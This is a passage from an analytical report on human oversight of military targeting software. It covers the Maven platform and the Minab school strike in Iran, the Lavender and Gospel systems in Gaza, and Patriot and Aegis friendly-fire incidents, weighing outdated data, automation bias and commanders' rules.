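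O'Connor cites a report that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had told Washington by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, though the war was still going on in November. Central Command runs US operations in the Middle East, and its staff prepared the strike that has raised the most questions about Maven.

### The school at Minab

Missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on the first morning of the war. The provincial governor put the time at about 10:45 (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). There is no final death toll. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults among the dead, while O'Connor gives a lower toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children.

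The US government has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike, but there is strong evidence that American forces carried it out. Analysts identified the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate them. Several news organisations reported that a preliminary US military inquiry also found American forces responsible.

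The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a March CNN report carried by KSL, gives the inquiry's explanation that Central Command worked out the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service. The building had once been part of the base, and the information did not reflect its separation. An analyst had noticed the change years earlier, but the note was in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report.

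| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school and the base in one compound | KSL |
| 2016 | Images show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school | KSL |
| 2019 | An analyst records the change, but the note does not reach the target database | The Decoder |
| December 2025 | Images show dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing | KSL |
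| 28 February 2026 | US missiles hit the school | KSL |

The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up, so its age alone would not explain the mistake. Someone may have kept the old label without comparing it with the image, or the image may have been too poor to show the change.

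The records may have been neglected partly because few analysts were watching Iran's navy. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the navy had not historically been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. War planners who suddenly needed naval targets would then have drawn on some of the agency's least maintained records.

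A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact and that neither a stray missile nor damage from the attack on the base explained the destruction. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The conclusion about the point of impact fits the preliminary US account, in which the missile hit the building its operators had targeted, but they had misidentified the building.

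### Warnings before the strike

The most serious claim about human control comes from Zachary Cohen's July article for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Cohen reported that senior commanders approved strikes, including the one that hit the school, after bypassing warnings in critical databases that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two sources told him that the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

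Other outlets' summaries of CNN's reporting add details. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says that the alerts appeared inside the platform staff used to develop targets. Common Dreams reports that the messages told officers the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". According to Harici, a senior officer had to approve a target before it could join the strike list. These details all come from the same few anonymous sources, so repetition by several outlets doesn't make them more reliable. It is unclear whether the platform was Maven or whether Maven displayed the alerts.

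If the sources are right, the computer gave a sound warning and commanders used their authority to proceed anyway. The usual worry is the reverse, that a commander will accept bad advice from a machine. There was a human in the loop, as the rules required, and that human's approval let the old record through. Evidently, a target could be approved despite the warnings without anyone checking it again. A time limit built into the software could have blocked it until someone did.

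Rechecking targets need not have taken long. If an analyst needed an hour to compare an old record with recent images, a figure invented for illustration, 25 analysts could re-examine 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. Some sites would need new images or more specialised knowledge, but the December picture of the courtyard already existed. At an hour per target, the same team would need 13 weeks to re-examine all 13,000 targets from the first month, so a commander with too few analysts might reasonably start with sites near homes, schools and hospitals.

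Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war rather than a blameless mistake, because armed forces must take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. CNN later reported that officers approved targets after a warning that the intelligence was old, which strengthens that argument because it is harder to excuse than missing an error nobody had pointed out.

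### Outdated data and wrong output

AI can contribute to a bad strike in different ways, which need different checks. If a detector marks a school as a barracks, an analyst may catch the error by looking at the image. But if the platform retrieves a database record that wrongly lists the school as part of a naval base, its output will match the database, so comparing the two won't reveal the error. Somebody has to find out when the record was last checked and then look at the site as it is now.

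The public evidence points to an outdated record as the cause of the Minab school strike. No published account describes a detector or language model that misidentified the school. Investigators considered that possibility, but officials who spoke to The New York Times thought new technology an unlikely cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* supports their view, explaining that the naval complex would have been a "deliberate" target, which planners select in advance from intelligence and satellite images, while the military uses AI mostly to find targets that are moving or not yet known.

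Air Force Times mentions Minab alongside Maven's old accuracy figures for recognising objects in images. Those figures have little bearing on Minab, where the question was what people used a building for and even a perfect tank detector would not have helped.

This evidence doesn't rule out that AI played a part. Maven could have ranked the site high on a list or matched it to a missile, as officials say it did for targets in the wider campaign. If so, it would have sped up a strike based on an old error. The platform might also have held the recent images without connecting them to the old record. An analyst who expected it to flag such a conflict might have taken the lack of a flag to mean that there was no conflict, which would be automation bias by omission. O'Connor cites media reports in which US officials blamed over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.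 People could have relied too much on AI even if every output was accurate, but no published evidence shows what those who handled the target assumed.

Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, writes that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The two accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target once an officer approves it. To determine Claude's part in this case, investigators would need the system's logs for the Minab site. They would have to establish whether a model mentioned the site, what material the model drew on, and whether anyone put the site on the list because the model had mentioned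 it.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks arguments over whether a human or a machine made a decision miss the larger risk. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can make the same error faster. He told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them.

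### The missing damage assessment

Lewis was also concerned about whether anyone checks the results of a strike afterwards, the last step in Maven's chain. US forces normally assess the damage from a notable strike in three phases. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, analysts, typically from the DIA, examine all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

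Cohen's sources said that the military completed the first two phases within a week and that both indicated American responsibility. Nobody had ordered the third by early July. One source attributed this to "damage control". In 2025 a DIA assessment had undercut President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official told Cohen instead that the case clearly needed a thorough inquiry by someone outside Central Command and the agencies involved, and that this inquiry replaced the third phase. The first source thought that both could have gone ahead at the same time.

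Whichever account is right, Central Command limited who could learn from the strike. It let only a handful of officers see what service members involved had told investigators, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. In Sheridan's terms, this cut the outer loop of supervision, in which people use what they learn from one operation to plan the next.

### What the Pentagon and the companies say

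The outside investigator submitted a report to Central Command in April. An official told Cohen that the command needed to examine the case further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Members of Congress still wanted to see the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in July in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. That month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried an Associated Press reconstruction of the attack, in which an official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

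Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays an October Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect the Minab school findings to be released before the 3 November elections. The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November.

Officials have said little about the software. Hegseth's office referred questions about AI's role to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation. Hegseth said that the United States never targets civilians. In July, Trump accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but doubted that there could be a conclusive report. He also suggested, without offering evidence, that satellite images of missile fragments at the school might be AI-generated.

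Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reports in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This is consistent with what journalists have learned about the records, but the lack of public evidence means less while the main investigation is secret. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). Without that information, a developer can't correct any error its model may have contributed. The military would have to find the error itself or share enough of the record for the company to find it.

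### Changes to Maven since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity near targets.

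These changes address part of what went wrong. Software that compared the 2013 compound with later images might well have detected the fence, and public information might have identified the school. But Maven cannot correct the military's official databases by itself. If it flags an error and nobody changes the record, another planner can retrieve the same wrong entry later. Letting the software edit the databases would also be risky, because a mistaken correction could relabel a real school as a barracks in every system that uses the record. A sensible compromise would be for Maven to send each discrepancy to a named analyst and hold the target until that analyst resolves it.

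Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets and that commanders still decide on every strike. According to CNN, commanders also made the decisions in February, when they had warnings and proceeded despite them. More warnings will help officers who lacked the information, but not those who had it and were in a hurry. Central Command has also tightened its review of planned targets before it authorises a strike. It is not public whether a senior officer can still waive the review.

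## Lavender and Gospel: the rules Israeli commanders set in Gaza

At Minab, commanders reportedly skipped a check to save time. Israeli intelligence officers say that commanders in Gaza relaxed the checks for thousands of targets at once and set the other rules that determined whom the army could bomb. The war began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Two systems helped the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) find targets. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures, and Lavender reportedly scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

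Much of what is public about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the news site +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generates targets. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald also carried, draws on documents and accounts from more than a dozen people who knew the systems. The IDF rejects the central claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully test these claims without access to the IDF's systems.

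Gospel combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. Dwoskin describes one that looks for a type of fabric Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. An analyst vets each proposal, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to a "target bank". Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, boasted that analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year, whereas the machine generated 100 a day. At that rate, there are 730 times as many targets to review.

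Some of Gospel's proposals are easier to check than others. An analyst can look for signs of a tunnel in an image. But Human Rights Watch (2024) notes media reports that Gospel also lists the family homes of suspected militants. The case for bombing a home depends on who lives there, so a mistake about that person means the building is wrongly listed too.

### From a score to a list

In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, gave a lecture about a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or a tool using the same technology. The tool uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers label the people whom the military already considers members of an armed group and leave everyone else unlabelled. The model learns which features the labelled people share and looks for those features in the rest of the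 population. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant reportedly raises a person's score, as does frequently changing phones or addresses. Abraham's sources said almost everyone in Gaza had a rating from 1 to 100.

The unlabelled people include both civilians and members the military has not found, so the model has no confirmed civilians to learn from. A high score means that someone resembles the known members, so a rating of 80 doesn't imply an 80% chance that the person is a militant. War also makes the clues less reliable. A teacher who has fled twice, bought a second-hand phone and stayed in a neighbourhood chat group with a militant would match several of them without having done anything hostile.

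The Unit 8200 lecturer described ranking the results and then choosing a threshold that determines who becomes a target. As with Maven's detectors, a lower threshold yields more targets and more false alarms. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted for more targets.

Raising the cut-off does not correct bad labels. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If so, the model learned to associate rescue workers' communication patterns with Hamas operatives, and other rescue workers could receive high scores.

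### The settings commanders reportedly chose

The cut-off was only one of several settings that could change the number of strikes while the model stayed the same.

| Setting | Reported values | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off score | Lower on days with few targets | More people on the list, with more errors among them | Abraham |
| Who counts as a human target | Senior commanders before the war, then every member of Hamas's military wing | Tens of thousands of people become eligible | Abraham |
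| Civilian deaths allowed per junior member | None before the war, then 15 or 20, with a temporary cut to five | More family homes become eligible | Abraham |
| Civilian deaths allowed per battalion or brigade commander | More than 100 on several occasions | Strikes on whole residential blocks become possible | Abraham |
| Human intelligence needed to confirm Lavender's prediction | Two pieces, then one, and sometimes none | Reviewers catch fewer errors | Dwoskin |
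| Occupancy at which a building gets a green light | 25% or less | More buildings go to a commander for a decision | Dwoskin |

Raising the limit on civilian deaths per strike can increase civilian deaths by more than it increases strikes. In a hypothetical example, Lavender has marked 1,000 people, and officers have located all of them at home. In 300 of the homes, a strike would kill four civilians on average and never more than five. In another 600, it would kill nine on average and never more than 15. In the other 100, it would kill more than 15. A limit of five permits 300 strikes, which would kill 1,200 civilians. A limit of 15 permits 900 strikes, which would kill 6,600. Tripling the limit therefore triples the strikes but multiplies the civilian deaths by five and a half, because the additional homes have more people in them.

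B. said that when the limit fell from 15 to 5, the officers found it hard to attack at all, because they couldn't bomb a house with the whole family at home. The limit later rose again. For comparison, Abraham cites the US general Peter Gersten, who said that the limit for a low-level commander in the campaign against Islamic State was typically zero. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

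The reported limits on civilian deaths have more support than most claims about Lavender. Dwoskin reports that Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, also put the limit at about 15 civilians for a junior member, and that The New York Times put it at 20. These accounts may rely on some of the same witnesses. Lavender probably had little to do with the highest limits, since the army already knew who Hamas's senior commanders were. One source told Abraham that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill a brigade commander, Ayman Nofal, in October 2023.

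A casualty limit also depends on an estimate of how many people are present. A soldier told Dwoskin that their unit used software to plan strikes on about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software estimated from mobile phone signals how many people were in a district and divided that by the number who normally lived there. If 900 of a district's 4,000 residents were still present, occupancy would be 22.5% and the software would show a green light, even though a building there could still be full. The count also left out children without phones and anyone whose battery had died, in a territory where Israel had cut the power lines.

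Relatively junior officers controlled some of the settings. A system called "Where's Daddy?" tracked the phones of marked people and alerted officers when those people entered a particular place, often the family home. One source told Abraham about adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system in a day, without asking anyone, because the number of attacks had fallen. The source later thought this was a serious decision for someone at that level to make.

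### Thirty-seven thousand names and 20 seconds

Four of Abraham's six sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. One source, B., said that this was the peak and that the number changed with the cut-off for marking someone as a suspect. The 37,000 were potential targets, and no public record shows how many of them the army attacked or killed.

The evidence for the 20-second review is narrower. B. reported spending about that long on each target, reviewing dozens a day, and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Reviewers checked that the target was male, often by listening to a voice, because the army assumed that the armed groups' military wings had no women. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. Officers also had to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill.

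According to the sources, the army approved this way of working about two weeks into the war. But another source, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, such strikes largely ended around the time the army dropped the fuller check. A further source, however, said the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked only when ground forces entered Gaza, which was later. The sources may have served in different units, but any estimate of how many people died after a 20-second review depends heavily on which dates are right.

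Abraham's sources were not all critics of the system. In *+972 and Local Call*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, he distinguishes whistleblowers from people who speak openly because they think everything in the war is justified. B. had doubts about the policy but trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Officers who see nothing wrong with a practice have less reason to invent it, though they may still generalise from their own unit.

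At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the IDF's "target factory" early in the war. If they had worked eight hours a day on nothing else, they could have spent an hour on every name in about 15 days, or five hours on every name in 77. The army could therefore have spent more than 20 seconds on each name, but fully investigating every junior suspect would have slowed the bombing considerably. One intelligence source defended the short reviews on those grounds, telling Abraham that a junior militant was not worth the time.

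### What 90% accuracy would leave

The army reportedly relied on a test in which intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it was right about 90% of the time. A 10% error rate would mean that 3,700 people on the list at its peak were marked by mistake. If the army bombed one of them at home under a limit of 15 civilian deaths, it could kill 16 civilians but officially count them as one militant and 15 civilians.

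The sample's size leaves some uncertainty. With 400 people, for example, a result of 90% would put the true figure between about 87% and 93%, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 errors on the full list. The larger doubt is whether the list still resembled the sample after commanders changed the cut-off. Suppose the test covered a list of 15,000 people, and a lower cut-off then added 22,000 with weaker scores, of whom only 70% were militants. The original group would contain 1,500 errors and the new one 6,600. Accuracy across the full list would fall to 78%, with 8,100 people marked by mistake instead of 3,700.

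It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham writes that the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas", which could include a police officer or a clerk, but he also writes that the 10% were not members of its military wing. Those are different standards, and working as a clerk for the Hamas government does not make someone a lawful target.

The test may also have missed errors that arose after Lavender produced a score. B. said most mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else, whom the army then bombed. Lavender could have been right about the phone's original owner. To detect such mistakes, the checkers would have had to establish who was carrying each phone at the time, and the phone could still have changed hands before the strike.

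### The Israeli military's account

*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that a person's inclusion cannot be the sole basis for treating them as a target. According to the IDF, Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to research. Under the procedure it describes, the analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF also says it assesses the expected civilian harm for each strike individually, which contradicts the claim that commanders set a fixed limit for all junior militants.

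These statements describe what the rules require, whereas Abraham's sources described what they did. Both could be accurate if units ignored the rules or if wartime orders relaxed them. The IDF's other denial is harder to reconcile with the evidence. It told The Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", but its own officer had described such a tool in the 2023 lecture, including how it ranked people. The IDF could mean that this tool was not Lavender or was no longer in use, but its response doesn't explain the discrepancy.

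### Hurried reviewers or permissive rules

In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues conclude from Dwoskin's investigation that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. The Post's evidence supports their point about commanders better than their conclusion that the early reports were wrong. Its sources said vetting a target took between three minutes and five hours, far longer than B.'s 20 seconds. But one soldier also said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which matches what B. told Abraham.

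The two explanations are compatible, because a rule can make a review short. B. needed only 20 seconds because the rule required only a check that the target was a man. Spending longer on that check would not have caught more male civilians unless commanders had also required evidence that the person belonged to an armed group. This was also not clearly automation bias among those who knew about the 10% error rate and accepted it, since they may have been wrong to accept it but still understood how accurate the software was.

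Senior commanders may have known less than analysts about the source of a finding. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but a former senior military official told Dwoskin that reports to the leadership did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. A commander who wanted stronger evidence for the algorithm's findings could not have told which findings those were. The distinction mattered because an internal audit had found that some Arabic-processing software misinterpreted key slang. For example, Hamas members often used the word for "watermelon" to mean a bomb, and one system could not distinguish this use from references to the fruit.

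### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

+972 Magazine's *Investigations* page summarises an August 2025 report on a classified Israeli database, which indicated that the army believed it had killed some 8,900 militants by May 2025. The report concluded that at least 83% of the dead in Gaza were civilians. That figure includes deaths from every kind of attack, so it doesn't measure how often Lavender was wrong. A June 2025 report, which is more directly relevant to the settings, found that the army used an algorithm it knew to be inaccurate to declare neighbourhoods "green", or empty of residents, and then bombed them.

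An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of AI tools from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times as high as before the October 2023 attack. This figure does not measure how much of that use went into choosing targets.

In September 2026, Abraham and Szor introduced their documentary in *‘NAZA’* (2026). The film has the same title, which is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 soldiers, mostly intelligence officers, and concluded that the army killed civilians intentionally. They also report that in many cases the intended target was not in the house. The film is not fully independent confirmation of the 2024 investigation, because Abraham worked on both and had already published some of the testimony in his articles. In *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*,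 an opinion piece in The Jewish Chronicle, Zlochin (2026) argues that the film misrepresents a system designed to reduce casualties, and questions whether the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe.

*Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a exchange two days into the war. Herzi Halevi, then head of the IDF, told ministers that the army had hit 1,500 targets from the air. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many. If the account is accurate, the demand for targets that B. described began well above the officers who set Lavender's cut-off. Ben Daniel rightly argues that a human signature on each strike reveals little when officers can approve targets in seconds, but the orders behind the signature would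 reveal a good deal.

Dated copies of those orders would settle much of the dispute. If they required an independent examination throughout the war, officers who checked only a target's sex were breaking the rules. If they authorised that check, the IDF's published procedure does not describe how the army worked in those weeks. Investigators could use the software's logs to find out how long each review took, what evidence the officer opened and how many of Lavender's suggestions the officer rejected. To judge the 90% figure, they would need the cut-off used for the sample and the checkers' definition of a correct match. To find out whether mistakes became more common when commanders lowered the cut-off, they would also need to compare each person's score with what the army later learned about who died in the strike.

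## Patriot and Aegis: air defence crews and automated threat identification

Air defence crews were checking a computer's identification of targets decades before Lavender, and they had minutes at most to do it. Their mistakes are easier to study than those in Gaza because governments have published findings from several inquiries. The US Army's Patriot fires from launchers on land and the US Navy's Aegis from warships. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help the crew identify the hostile ones and guide interceptor missiles towards them.

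### How a radar track becomes a target

A track is the computer's running record of one object on the radar. The crew or the computer labels the object as friend, unknown or hostile, using its position, speed, course, altitude and electronic emissions. They also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery or ship sends a signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply could mean that the aircraft is hostile, its transponder is broken or the equipment that sent the signal is faulty.

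In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues compare how much of the work of identifying threats and firing on them Patriot and Aegis can each do without the crew. A crew can let the computer identify threats and decide for itself whether to fire, or it can leave both tasks to the computer.

| What the computer does | Patriot setting | Aegis setting | If the crew does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
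| Shows the track's data | Manual identification | Manual identification | The track gets no identity |
| Labels the track | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine | The computer's label stands |
| Picks out threats for the crew to engage | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine | No missile launches |
| Fires at threats that meet set conditions | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine | A missile launches |

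The crew is in the loop in the third row and on the loop in the fourth, where it can only halt an engagement. An Aegis "doctrine" is a rule that the crew can switch on alone or with others. For example, one sends IFF queries to everything in a chosen area, and another clears tracks that match the pattern of bad weather. Patriot crews have fewer choices. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the computer's logic. He was also the lead author of *The Human Side of Automation*.

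Patriot took its automatic firing logic from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Nearly everything Safeguard tracked there would have been hostile, but Patriot works lower, among friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for people to manage each step. Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war with far too much confidence in the automatic mode.

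The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a poor setting for automated threat identification. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board review that counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft flights in the first 30 days. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But by Hawley's count it made only 11 engagements in the war, so those two aircraft accounted for 18% of them. As in the Maven example, the share was high because real targets were rare.

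### The Tornado and the F/A-18

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at it. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired. The Tornado's two crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

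The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

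The crew also had very little other information. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, a fault that did not always trigger a warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture and could contact headquarters only through another battery's radio.

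US Central Command emphasised the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed about the crew but found that the rules were not robust enough to prevent this kind of mistake. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were firing automatically at the time, whereas the Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile. In either case, the crew had no access to the only evidence that contradicted the computer's classification.

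Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody died.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a human check before firing by keeping launchers on standby while the batteries stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, the system reported a nonexistent ballistic missile near Karbala. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that Patriot radars close together could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted the crews to prepare, but a ready launcher in automatic mode fires at once. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the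 strike killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In other accounts, people played a more deliberate part in the launch. *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) describes two batteries and a command centre that became more confident as their reports matched, until the centre ordered the launch. Brookings cites a 2019 study in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". If interference between the radars caused the false track, the matching reports were weak evidence, because the same fault could have misled both batteries. If Hawley is right about the order, the mistaken launch was triggered by a step that commanders had added to prevent such launches.

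### Hawley's argument about training

Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". A crew that can't tell when the computer is wrong will approve whatever it recommends. The crew's approval then only delays firing, and the system fires at the same targets in semi-automatic mode as in automatic mode.

Hawley blames the Army for much of this. After 1991 it gave operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. Training focused on certifying crews for the duty rota, and they could pass by performing rote drills. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode, so his explanation is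 not just hindsight.

Training may not be enough, even on Hawley's own account. He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job, because people are so bad at staying alert for hours and then stepping in. He also does not want crews to check everything, because operators who trust the computer too little could be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once.

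The Tornado case supports him only in part. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have done much, since the IFF failures left them so little time and information. A crew that had practised with false alarms might have waited for the track to change, and the British inquiry suggests that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the crew. A working link to headquarters might have given them a reason to take that risk.

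### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 appeared on its radar. The captain decided to fire within about four minutes, and two missiles killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the Aegis data showed that it was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off.

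Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. Ding claims only that the system supplied accurate altitude data. Even that shows the crew had better information than it used, though a climb alone does not prove that an aircraft is civilian.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another US warship, the Stark, a year earlier, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. Official investigators thought the crew had unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack it expected. Ding puts more weight on the display, which showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To tell, operators had to compare readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a battle.

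An operator may have read the range as the altitude. Suppose, with invented figures, that an airliner climbs from 7,000 to 12,000 feet while its distance from the ship falls from 20 miles to 12. An operator who mistakes the range for the altitude would think the airliner was descending. Another possible explanation involves the track numbers. The airliner was first numbered 4474, but Aegis may have switched it to 4131, a number assigned by another ship, and 4474 then passed to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Aegis gave no alert when it reassigned a number. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have learned that it was descending, which was true of the Navy aircraft.

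The Vincennes crew is the usual example of operators relying on their system too little, in contrast to the Patriot crews. That description fits if they saw the correct altitude and disregarded it. If they mistook the range for the altitude or looked up the wrong aircraft, they relied on the computer but misunderstood its display. In that case, telling them to trust Aegis more would not have helped, but an arrow marking each aircraft as climbing or descending might have.

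Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, told Ding about arguing for such an indicator in the 1970s and "literally screaming" at a boss over it. Ding's other evidence is less open to hindsight than one person's memory of an old dispute. Three weeks after the shootdown, government auditors published a report that drew on interviews from before the shootdown. They found that the Navy had tested Aegis in conditions that let crews guess when and from which direction a simulated attack would come.

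### Army and Navy practice compared

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy taught their crews to treat similar machines differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each track, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and a training manual warned them that IFF equipment might be faulty. On this view, the Army's habits encouraged crews to accept the system's label even when it was wrong, while the Navy's left crews more room to overrule the system, including when it was right.

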